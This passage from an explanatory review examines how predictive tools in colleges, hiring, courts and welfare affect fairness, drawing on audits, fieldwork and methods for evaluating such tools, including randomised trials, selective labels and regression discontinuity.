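Ionescu and colleagues measured the first effect in 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. The harm was greatest when the group with the higher rate of the condition was also a minority, with 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority affected. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. The model missed about 82 more cases for every 10,000 members of that group, while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

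A missed case in medicine may be a patient who goes without treatment, while in Amsterdam it was an applicant who escaped investigation. The same statistical correction can therefore deny a group help in one institution and spare it investigation in another.

### Corrections from outside the model

Amsterdam could retrain Smart Check because it had built the model itself. Many public bodies instead buy software whose workings the vendor keeps secret, and they can adjust only its output. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what such adjustments achieve, using real student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The study simulated the limits that a vendor's contract imposes and did not observe a deployed system.

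The college uses an early warning system to predict which new students will not finish their programme in the time allowed, so that advisers can offer help. The researchers could not alter the vendor's model, so they built a replica of the same general type from the college's records. They had 168,550 records of first-semester students and set aside 42,138 to measure the results. They treated the replica as a closed model and applied six published methods for making its predictions fairer.

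Here, students who are flagged get help. The system can make a mistake by missing a student who will not finish or by flagging one who will. The table shows the results when the researchers applied each method to gender.

| Correction | Predictions changed | Non-finishers missed: women | Non-finishers missed: men | Finishers flagged: women | Finishers flagged: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.1% | 40.6% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
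| Choose a new threshold for everyone | 942 | 60.9% | 45.0% | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| Fit a separate adjustment for each group | 0 | 56.1% | 40.6% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Change borderline predictions by group | 1,688 | 49.6% | 34.1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Reverse predictions with high "bias scores" | 4,842 | 83.7% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Replace predictions that a second model rates as biased | 0 | 56.1% | 40.6% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
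| Set thresholds that flag about half of each group | 14,329 | 12.1% | 11.8% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

Two of the methods changed nothing. The bias-score method narrowed the gaps between women and men by predicting success for almost everybody. The gap in finishers wrongly flagged fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap in non-finishers missed fell from 15.5 points to 10.3. But most of the students who needed help, in both groups, would have dropped off the advisers' lists. McConvey and colleagues call this *fairness theatre*, meaning adjustments that improve the figures on an institution's dashboard while the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse.

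The last method in the table found nearly nine in ten of the students who would not finish, but it flagged about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues consider such a list useless for deciding whom to see first. It might still suit a college that offered something cheap, such as a reminder about tutoring.

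Two methods widened a gap between domestic and international students. As the researchers implemented them, both methods assumed that the smallest group was disadvantaged and gave it more favourable predictions. A favourable prediction might get a job applicant an interview, but here it meant that a student would not be offered help. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. It also missed 56.3% of the international students who would not finish, compared with 43.8% of the domestic students who would not. One of the methods changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students, and the share of international non-finishers missed rose to 77.3%.

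The researchers then set both methods to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success. One narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16 points to 9 but missed more of the domestic students who would not finish. The other changed nothing, because its other rules effectively prevented it from correcting predictions for a majority.

Results for very small groups mean little. The college combined non-binary students, students who declined to state their gender and students with missing data into one category, which had only 42 members in the test data. The published rates imply that 18 of them finished and 24 did not. A method that raised the share of finishers correctly identified from 66.7% to 72.2% therefore changed the result by one student.

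McConvey and colleagues could not check how closely their replica matched the vendor's model, so the exact percentages may not apply to the college's real system. The college's records also count a student who transferred to another institution as a failure. Nobody observed advisers using the corrected lists, so the study measures which students would have been flagged but doesn't show whether they would have received useful help.

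### Hiring through Barcelona Activa

Barcelona's city council runs an employment service, Barcelona Activa, that finds candidates for employers through a commercial platform, TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the service's records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each of the roughly 497,000 entries pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The audit follows candidates through seven stages, though much of what happened at each stage was not recorded.

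| Stage | What happens | What the auditors could not examine, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether staff checked its requirements for bias, because the agency has no documented procedure for this |
| 2 | The agency assigns an analyst | Whether analysts make consistent decisions, because the agency has no means of comparing them |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | The terms, because nobody records them |
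| 4 | TalentClue searches its profiles | The matching and ranking rules, because they are the vendor's secret |
| 5 | TalentClue returns a list | Who was left out, because the agency has no record of them |
| 6 | The analyst makes a shortlist | The reasons for each choice, because nobody writes them down |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | How employers decided, because the agency does not systematically collect the results |

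TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency does not record whether they do. The auditors could therefore measure how the candidate pool changed between some stages, but could not determine what changed it.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. The shortlists for better jobs were less equal.

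| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs are below the common warning level of 0.80. The ratio for high-salary jobs is slightly above it, but women were still clearly less likely to reach those shortlists. A count of hires cannot show this pattern because a low-paid part-time job counts the same as a high-paid full-time one. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average, and women were at a disadvantage in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

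The contrast between the overall result and the detailed ones is evidence that an average can hide disparities. Galdón-Clavell presents it as evidence that auditing a model alone is not enough, but it supports that claim less well. The overall result came from hiring records at the end of the process, nobody tested TalentClue's model separately, and an auditor who examined only the software could also have broken the results down by salary. The finding of equality among people hired is also uncertain, because it relies on employer outcomes that the agency did not collect systematically.

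The detailed gaps do not prove discrimination either. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts decide which vacancies to match candidates with. But the data contain nothing on candidates' skills or experience, so the auditors could not compare equally qualified women and men. About 24% of the records also lack a gender. The significance tests may overstate certainty, since one person can appear in many entries.

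The most extreme disparity is in age. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appear in the data. Employers or analysts may have excluded them, they may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell over that period, from roughly 18% to 9%. Halving the rates for both women and men would have left a gap of a little over 3 points, so the relative difference narrowed too. The reason is unknown, as the city had not documented any retraining or deliberate reform, and the mix of candidates and vacancies may have changed.

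The records also contain no period in which analysts worked without TalentClue. The audit shows that women were less likely to reach the shortlists for better-paid jobs, but without that comparison it cannot show whether the platform widened the gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged. The cause of the gap is unclear too, because either an analyst's choice of keywords or the vendor's ranking could produce the same shortlist.

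## Interviews and observation inside institutions

A researcher who watched Barcelona's analysts at work could have seen the search terms that the hiring records left out. Interviews and observation can also reveal who really makes a decision and which goals people have stopped pursuing. But fieldworkers mostly describe mechanisms that could widen or narrow a disparity, and seldom measure the disparity itself.

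### One scanner, two hospitals

The best-known study of this kind, which Selbst and colleagues cited, is Stephen Barley's *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (1986). It describes how two Massachusetts hospitals started using identical CT scanners. Barley shadowed doctors and technologists before the scanners arrived and for almost nine months afterwards. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the events in detail.

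At the hospital Barley called Suburban, the first radiologist and two of the four technologists already knew CT. The radiologist gave the technologists more discretion as they proved competent, and by the end of the third week they had started solving problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience joined the rota. The technologists had to teach them without seeming to, and the doctors, anxious about making a serious mistake, blamed the technologists for faults in the machine. Eventually the doctors withdrew to their office and left the technologists to decide how to run the scans.

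At the other hospital, Urban, the doctors in charge knew about CT but the eight technologists didn't. The doctors gave orders without explaining them, sometimes contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The orders seemed arbitrary, so the technologists kept asking what to do next. The doctors concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn and supervised them more closely. The two groups began to consult each other only after the hospital transferred four technologists and brought in inexperienced radiologists, and even then the doctors stayed to guide the scans.

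Black and colleagues explain the difference by relative expertise, meaning how much each group knew about the scanner compared with the other. But Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's data with different statistical assumptions, such as a curved trend instead of a straight one, and found that the two departments had not decentralised their decisions at different rates. This weakens Barley's statistical claim more than it weakens his direct observations of how people treated each other. Barley did not study whether patients received equal treatment, so the hospitals are evidence only that the same machine can give authority to different people.

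### Tools that people ignore

Staff may also decline to use a tool. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compared criminal courts with online newsrooms, where software such as Chartbeat counts each article's readers. *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York, and gathered information on three American courts and one French one. Managers in both fields praised the tools as modern and rational, but many of the people who were supposed to use the tools did not use them.

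Christin found that people in both newsrooms and courts limited an algorithm's influence through foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism. A writer can drag their feet by not looking at the traffic figures they have, and court staff can game a risk tool by adjusting the inputs until the score matches their own opinion. A former prosecutor criticised the tools openly, telling Christin that "the output is only as good as the input". This gap between intended and actual use could affect fairness, but Christin did not measure any effect on defendants.

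*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) studied a tool that judges ignored almost completely. Since July 2020, Pennsylvania has scored many defendants from 0 to 18 before sentencing, using factors such as age, gender and earlier convictions. Judges never see the score. If it is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form to suggest that the judge order a report on the defendant's background. The state hoped these reports would help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison.

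Pruss interviewed 15 judges, three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. These add up to 22 people, although the paper's abstract gives 23. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it affected whether they ordered a report.

The judges' most common reason was that the tool was no use to them. They already had habits for when to order a report, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful because in many counties a judge could get the same information by talking to the defendant. Many also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, who didn't believe the county used it, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Others mentioned racial bias or thought their own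 experience was a better guide.

Brayne and Christin had argued that professionals resist such tools because they fear losing skills or coming under closer surveillance by managers. Pruss thinks this explains only a little of the resistance in Pennsylvania. Most of the judges followed the state's sentencing guidelines, and over half wanted different information when sentencing, such as evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending. Pruss instead blames the tool's history. The commission received more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile, and removed the most controversial features one by one, including the display of the score. These changes made the tool less controversial but left it providing judges with almost no information.

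If no judge acts on a tool's recommendations, they cannot change a disparity in sentences, however well the tool scores on fairness metrics. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the Pennsylvania tool's accuracy and fairness. They assumed that judges would follow every recommendation and projected that counties would order reports at more similar rates. The commission later found that the rates had not become more similar.

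Ignoring the tool may have spared some defendants harm. Judges who followed its recommendation to order a background report might have kept low-risk defendants in jail longer, because a report can take 60 days or more and these defendants often face short sentences. Pruss did not measure this or any other fairness outcome.

Pruss, who discloses involvement in campaigns against such technology, concludes that states should abandon risk tools because they cost a lot and have shown no benefit. The study is good evidence that Pennsylvania wasted its effort, but weaker evidence about risk tools in general, because Utah's judges and Colorado's social workers did change their decisions when they saw a score.

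### Where discretion goes

Brayne and Christin also proposed, based on fieldwork with police and in a criminal court, that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. Pruss found some unexpected support for this in Pennsylvania, where probation officers have wide discretion in preparing background reports and, in one county, recommend a specific sentence.

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied discretion outside the courtroom in more detail. Riley interviewed 74 people, mostly pretrial officers and their supervisors, who collect the information for a bail score before a judge sees it. The interviews covered several states, but 48 were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same tool. Officers there can formally override its recommendation if they give the court a written reason. They can also change the result, without leaving any record,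 by how they enter the facts.

Virginia's tool, for example, counts people as employed if they work 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a child or relative. One officer told Riley that work should count whether or not the person paid tax on it, but another officer could reasonably ask for proof. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 defendants who work 20 hours a week, and 90 in group A and 60 in group B have payslips. An officer who insists on payslips will record 10 people in A and 40 in B as unemployed, which will raise their scores. An auditor who relied on the recorded data would not notice the disparity, because the tool treats everybody listed as unemployed in the same way.

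Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, so some defendants never get a score. Jail staff have to arrange the interview, and pretrial officers suspected that some staff avoided the trouble by reporting that defendants had declined. A judge may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail score tested in Dane County and Utah, needs no interview but still leaves room for judgement. It uses earlier violent convictions as a risk factor, and a pretrial manager in another state told Riley that counties there interpreted the same risk factors differently. Riley's interviews show several ways a disparity could enter a score, but not how large it would be or which group it would hurt.

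Judges can choose when to mention a risk score as well as whether to follow it. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, where a bail hearing typically lasts about five minutes. The judges cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased the pressures on them. These pressures were heavy caseloads with few resources, the duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and the risk of public criticism if a release went wrong.

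If judges cite a score only when it supports detention, the score makes harsh decisions look objective without making other decisions more lenient. In Kentucky, by contrast, recommendations seem to have let judges be lenient with less risk of blame. Esthappan's interviews explain why judges use scores selectively. They cannot show whether judges do so more often against black defendants, which would require comparing similar cases.

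The rules of the court also limit what a judge can do. In *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) draws on observations of pretrial hearings and interviews with lawyers to argue that researchers have concentrated on judges' personal attitudes and neglected the laws and procedures that determine how judges can act on a score.

### Which goals fade

A tool can change what an institution tries to achieve, even if staff use it as intended. For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) spent four months in 2023 studying Centennial College in Ontario, Canada. They interviewed 33 people, from students to vice presidents. Over the previous decade, public funding for Ontario's colleges had fallen from 54% to 32% of their income, and managers hoped data would help them use scarce resources and raise revenue.

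The college's early warning system shows advisers a red, yellow or green label for each student, based on the student's predicted chance of graduating. One data scientist built it with software that chooses the model automatically. Teachers had no part in the design, and some did not know which decisions the college based on algorithms. The data scientist would say only that the model's accuracy was "more than half".

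For new students, the most predictive combination was age, programme and season of application. This surprised the advisers, who had their own informal ways of spotting struggling students and could not tell from an application date what help a student needed. But a director in their division said of the ten years of data behind the result, "it's hard to argue with that". The system directed advisers to individual students, although the college chooses which programmes to offer and when they start.

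McConvey and Guha conclude that power moved from the academic and student divisions to the business division, which controls the data office. Departments increasingly needed data to win arguments about resources, and the business division had the most influence over which data existed and what they seemed to show. Some departments resisted by building their own dashboards. Identifying struggling students had been part of a teacher's relationship with a class, but it came to mean finding those in the bottom quarter of predicted graduation rates.

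McConvey and Guha also say that the system worsens existing inequities, but their evidence shows only that it could. They found that the college had no procedure for checking the model for bias, and they did not test the model themselves. McConvey and colleagues later tested corrected predictions on Ontario student records, which was a step towards measuring such effects.

Governments can also start to define a social problem by what their software records. In *AI public value creation*, Cordella and Gualdi (2026) studied SISFOH, the system Peru uses to decide which households are poor enough for welfare. They argue that officials came to justify decisions by the objectivity of the computation and to define the public benefit in narrow, measurable terms, and that rigid processing replaced staff discretion. They call the result *lock-in*, because a definition of need once open to political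 debate becomes part of an infrastructure that is hard to revise. According to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, they want governments to keep such systems open to democratic challenge, not to avoid AI.

*AI drifting and converting emergency policies* (Gualdi and Ong, 2025) describes how the government used this definition of poverty in the pandemic to choose who would receive an emergency payment of 380 soles, about $110. SISFOH classifies households as "not poor", "poor" or "very poor" using signs such as salary, electricity consumption and vehicle ownership. A taxi driver who had just lost all income, for example, would still have owned a car. Some households in need received nothing while others received money they were not entitled to, and the errors affected nearly 10% of recipients. The government then added other payments and moved towards universal coverage. This suggests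 that lock-in has limits, at least when an emergency makes the errors politically damaging.

Less visible errors can last longer. The Pulitzer Center reports that thousands of older people in extreme poverty lost a state pension because of mistakes in SISFOH. Correcting a mistake depended almost entirely on the pensioner, who had to start a procedure that could take months or years. Some found out only when they went to the bank, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. A new directive allows any person or institution to report an error. Unlike most of the evidence from fieldwork, these reports document actual outcomes. But the number of wrongful removals does not show whether SISFOH treats some groups worse than others, or whether officials made fewer mistakes before they had it.

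### Small samples and simultaneous reforms

Field researchers can study only the places that let them in, and institutions often adopt a tool while other things are changing.

| Study | People interviewed | How researchers found them | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruss | 15 judges and 7 others | Invitations in five counties, then referrals | The pandemic disrupted training on the tool |
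| Riley | 74 | Winners of a grant for reducing jail populations, referrals, then Virginia's pretrial agencies | Other efforts to reduce jail populations |
| Esthappan | 27 judges and 46 others | Four courts, chosen partly for convenience | Two of the counties were about to reform bail |
| McConvey and Guha | 33 | One college, where McConvey worked | Public funding was falling and tuition was frozen |
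| Gualdi and Ong | 6 | Senior policymakers who ran the programme | The pandemic |

A small sample can show that something happens but not how often. None of the 15 judges in Pennsylvania recalled the tool changing a decision. Even if Pruss had chosen them at random, the tool could still have influenced up to about 18% of judges. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and they were probably more interested in risk tools than most. This bias makes the finding of non-use more convincing, since less interested judges probably would not have used the tool more. The commission's figures on reports, which do not depend on anyone's memory, also support this finding.

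People also describe their own behaviour unreliably. Nine of the judges Pruss interviewed said that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. A judge who sincerely denies that a score matters may still be influenced by it, which is why the before-and-after studies compared actual sentences. Findings also depend on who is interviewed. Peru's former ministers can explain why they relied on SISFOH, but not what it is like to lose a pension. *Targeting as a social experience* (2026) describes ten focus groups with benefit recipients in the Peruvian district of Puno, but a sample of recipients can miss people whom the system wrongly rejected.

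None of these studies covers generative AI. The public-sector tools all produce a score, a category or a recommendation, which a researcher can compare with what the official then did. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to summarise a file may leave no equivalent record, so direct observation could be even more important.

The other changes listed in the table could also explain some of what researchers saw. At Centennial College, a shortage of money might have strengthened the business division even without an algorithm. McConvey and Guha treat the shortage as part of the cause, but they studied only one college, after adoption, so they cannot show how much the software added. Barley's design was better for this purpose because it had two sites and included observations from before the scanners arrived. Relations at Suburban deteriorated in the fourth week, when the radiologists had changed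 but the scanner was the same.

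## How to measure a tool's effect on a whole institution

Fieldwork can show how a tool changes an office, but evaluators have to count cases to learn whether people were treated more equally afterward. Before collecting data, they have to decide whom to count, which outcome matters, what to compare the tool with and how long to wait.

### Choosing the people, outcome, baseline and time horizon

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups qualify for housing aid, and 500 from each group apply. The city approves 250 from group A and 200 from group B. It then adopts a scoring tool that comes with a longer online form. Group A again submits 500 applications and gets 250 approvals, but group B submits only 360 and gets 180. The gap in approval rates has fallen from 10 percentage points to zero among applicants, but it has grown from 5 points to 7 among everyone who qualifies. The city's files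 cover only applicants, so an evaluator would need a census or a survey to find the gap among everyone who qualifies.

Housing aid approvals are easy to count, but they don't show whether the aid keeps people housed, which is its purpose. In the working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that institutions mostly collect data for their own administration, so the outcome they record is often a stand-in for the one that matters. They suggest checking whether a conclusion holds across several imperfect measures, such as rearrests and missed court dates.

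The old process is the natural baseline, although an office that rejected a model might not have kept it. Liu and colleagues borrow the term *bureaucratic counterfactual* for the manual rules that an organisation would otherwise use. Housing agencies, for example, may give priority to people with local ties or poor health. Another possible baseline is spending the tool's budget on more housing. A tool could narrow a gap compared with the old rules and still achieve less than the same money spent elsewhere.

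How long an evaluation should run depends on the outcome it measures. A court knows its bail decision the same day, but a school may wait four years to learn whether a student graduates. Early results can also mislead if officials follow a new score at first and later lose interest, as Virginia's judges seem to have done. Scores also affect other decisions. Lawyers may consider a bail score when they negotiate a guilty plea, so an evaluation that ends at the bail hearing would miss any effect on the sentence. An evaluator can't trace every such use but can say which ones the study left out.

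### From score to decision to outcome

Liu and colleagues argue that adopting a prediction tool is a policy intervention, which researchers should evaluate like any other social programme. They separate whether the tool's score changes a decision from whether that decision changes an outcome. Testing a score against old records, which computer scientists call *benchmarking*, measures neither effect.

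A study that measures only the final outcome cannot show where a failure occurred. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, randomly chosen caseworkers received suggestions about which employment programme would most help each job seeker, but they largely ignored them. If researchers had counted only the people who found work, they might have blamed the programmes.

Considering the second link may also change what a tool should predict. Suppose a school has 100 places for tutoring, which raises the graduation rate of the weakest students from 40% to 42% and that of students in the middle from 70% to 85%. If the school gives the places to the students at highest risk, two more will graduate. If it gives them to the students who would benefit most, 15 more will. A school may still prefer to help those who are worst off, but Liu and colleagues want institutions to make this choice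 openly instead of defaulting to a risk score.

Fairness can mean that students who would benefit from tutoring are equally likely to get it, whichever group they belong to. This is harder to measure than an error rate, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without tutoring. The evaluator has to make an assumption, such as that tutoring never stops anyone from graduating, or report a range of possible answers.

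### When detention hides the outcome

Courts have a related problem, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so nobody can count the wrongful detentions. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that a randomised trial can still measure how much a tool changes the number of wrongful detentions.

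Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a judge who decides alone and 1,000 to a judge who also sees a risk score.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Released, new crime | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| Detained | 300 | 260 | −40 |
| Wrongly detained | Unknown | Unknown | −30 |

Because the assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same number, N, of people who would commit no crime if released. The judge alone wrongly detains N − 560 of them, and the judge with the score wrongly detains N − 590, which is 30 fewer whatever N is.

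The score has prevented 30 wrongful detentions and led to 10 more releases that ended in a crime. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. In this example, a court should prefer to use the score if it considers a wrongful detention at least a third as bad as a release that ends in a crime.

An evaluator can repeat the calculation for each group of defendants. But if wrongful detentions fell by 40 per 1,000 in group A and by 20 in group B, the gap between the groups might have grown or shrunk. It grew if group B was already worse off, and it may have shrunk if group A was. The trial does not directly show which group was worse off, because the starting levels are unknown. An evaluator can estimate them using courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of people strict judges detain, so their cases supply some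 of the missing outcomes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compare the judge with an algorithm that decides alone, even if no court has ever let it do so. They can usually find only a range for the difference in mistakes. Suppose the algorithm would detain 100 people whom the judge released, 25 of whom went on to commit a crime. It would correct 25 mistakes and make 75 new ones, a net increase of 50. Suppose it would also release 20 people whom the judge detained. Overall, it would make 30 more mistakes than the judge if none of those 20 would have committed a crime and 70 more if all of them would have, so it is worse in either case. If it would instead release 60 people whom the judge detained, the range would run from 10 fewer mistakes to 110 more, and the data could not show whether the algorithm or the judge makes fewer mistakes.

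With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model made worse bail decisions than the Dane County judge. They published that result in 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

The method assumes that a score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if a judge told defendants their scores, since knowing them might change how the defendants behaved. The method also counts a detention as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime if released, even if the court's decision would not have prevented the crime. The approach that Imai and colleagues proposed with the Utah trial avoids this second problem and also allows for people whom cash bail makes more likely to offend.

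This requires the stronger assumption that judges' decisions are as good as random among people whose files look the same. That is plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained everything the judges had seen, but less so in Dane County, where lawyers could tell the judge things at the hearing that are not in the researchers' data.

### Inequality and power

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe proposed measuring how a tool changes inequality across the population. They objected that the usual definitions of fairness accept any inequality that differences in merit seem to justify, and overlook inequality within groups.

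Suppose an agency has 100 temporary workers but only enough work for 50 of them each month. Its old test is so inaccurate that selection is nearly random, and most people work about six months a year. A more accurate tool picks the same 50 people every month. The tool has lower error rates for every group and treats equally skilled people equally, but half the workers now have a full year's income and the other half have none. To detect this, an evaluator would compare the distribution of income with and without the tool, for example by calculating the share of total income that goes to the poorest fifth of workers.

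Kasy and Abebe also propose examining power, meaning who gets to choose the tool's objective. An evaluator can start from the tool's decisions and calculate how much weight each person's welfare must have had for those decisions to be the best ones. In the lending model described earlier, a bank refused applicants with a 67–80% chance of repaying, although a loan would on average have raised their credit scores. That policy is best only if the bank's profit counts for much more than the applicants' gain. The calculation shows whose interests a tool serves, but finding out how those people came to control it requires fieldwork.

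### What to randomise

The simplest trial randomises cases, so an official sees a score for some people and not for others. But officials may treat a score differently when they see it only occasionally. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge who follows a score more often as it becomes more familiar.

Suppose judges deciding alone would release equal shares of black and white defendants. For every 100 defendants in each group, the score recommends releasing 30 white and 10 black defendants whom the judge would otherwise detain. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases follows these recommendations 50% of the time, and a judge who sees it in every case follows them 80% of the time.

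| | Extra white releases | Extra black releases | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the score in half of cases | 15 | 5 | 10 points |
| Judge sees the score in every case | 24 | 8 | 16 points |

A trial that randomly assigned scores to half the cases would measure a gap of 10 points, but full adoption would create one of 16. In general, suppose a judge follows the score with probability b + a × (share of cases with a score), and following it would change the decision in a share ρ of cases. The trial then understates the change in decisions under full adoption by aρ/2.

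A trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption. Judges may have a limited capacity to respond to high-risk warnings, and may ignore a larger share when they see all of them than when a trial shows them only half. Hospitals have a similar problem with frequent alarms. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation of a widely used sepsis model that raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, yet missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

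Statisticians call such spillovers between cases *interference*. Imai and colleagues tested for it in Dane County and found no significant evidence of it. But their test rearranged which cases had scores while keeping the overall share of cases with scores the same, so it could not detect an effect of changing that share. In simulations based on the Dane County data, changing how often each judge saw the score altered the estimated effect for non-white women by up to ten times, but hardly altered it for white men. Interference of this kind could therefore distort measured disparities between groups as well as average effects.

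One solution is to randomise officials, so that some always see the score and others never do. This takes many officials, because a trial with only two judges could not separate the tool's effect from the judges' own habits. If colleagues share advice or work in teams, randomising whole offices is better. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which the US Department of Education randomised 73 schools with about 38,000 students. About half the schools received a system that warned them which students might drop out. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but there was no effect on suspensions or low grades. A trial like this is less precise than one that randomises the same number of students individually, because students in the same school share teachers, budgets and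 neighbourhoods.

Separate offices can still interfere with each other if they depend on the same limited resource. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health service that did well in a pilot but had no effect in a larger trial. The service had too few staff, so each additional patient slowed the help others received.

An institution that wants every office to have the tool eventually can use a *staggered rollout*, introducing the tool to offices in random order. At each date, the evaluator compares offices that have the tool with offices still waiting for it. Offices that adopted early make a poor baseline for later ones, because the tool's effect on the early adopters may still be changing. The comparison ends when the last office adopts the tool, so the evaluator cannot detect slow effects if the rollout is quick.

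If the tool is already in use everywhere, an evaluator can still use regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a threshold. Wisconsin's dropout warnings are a good example of what this method can establish.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin launched a system that predicts whether students in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, family income and race. It labels each student as low, moderate or high risk. The state advises schools to help high-risk students first, but does not require them to. About two-thirds of districts regularly looked at the predictions.

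Perdomo and colleagues examined the system with data on about 215,000 eighth-grade students. Its predictions were informative, since nearly 97% of the students it labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones.

The predictions were also more accurate for non-white students than for white students, but this put non-white students at a disadvantage. Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating, the system predicted a chance of about 60% for non-white students and 35% for white students. A school that first helped the students with the lowest predictions would therefore help white students before equally vulnerable non-white students. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had made graduation less equal.

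One way to estimate the effect of a high-risk label is to compare students on either side of the cutoff. Wisconsin applied the label if a student's predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin of error, was below 78.5%. Students just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just outside it. That is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect or a large one.

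Like any comparison at a threshold, this one does not measure the effect of the whole system. Schools could also see predictions for students just outside the high-risk group, most of whom had a moderate-risk label. A warning might also have a larger or smaller effect on students who were much further behind.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They built one model that used every available fact and another that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Each model picked the 11% of students it rated at highest risk, the same share as the state's high-risk group. Of the students chosen by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the simpler one.

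For a state deciding whom to help, this difference may not matter. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is roughly 7,150. If extra support raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 360 more will graduate whichever model chooses the students. This assumes support works equally well for whichever group a model chooses. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that it worked better for some students than others, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

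The money could therefore go to schools. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. More than two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90% qualify for free or cheaper lunches. Smaller classes and better buildings can help a whole school, but a prediction about one student isn't a reason to pay for them. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". In 2019–20, over 94% of the state's white students graduated on time, compared with 75% of its Black students. The school-level approach could also narrow this gap, though the study did not estimate by how much.

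Funding by school overlooks struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of students in the test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model, but were not in the simpler model's high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues expect these students' schools to have more staff time for them. They also warn that the approach works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated by income, and may not work in a place like New York City.

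Individual predictions may be more useful when they come with substantial help. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advice together, so the advice may have caused most of the increase.

### Following people after release

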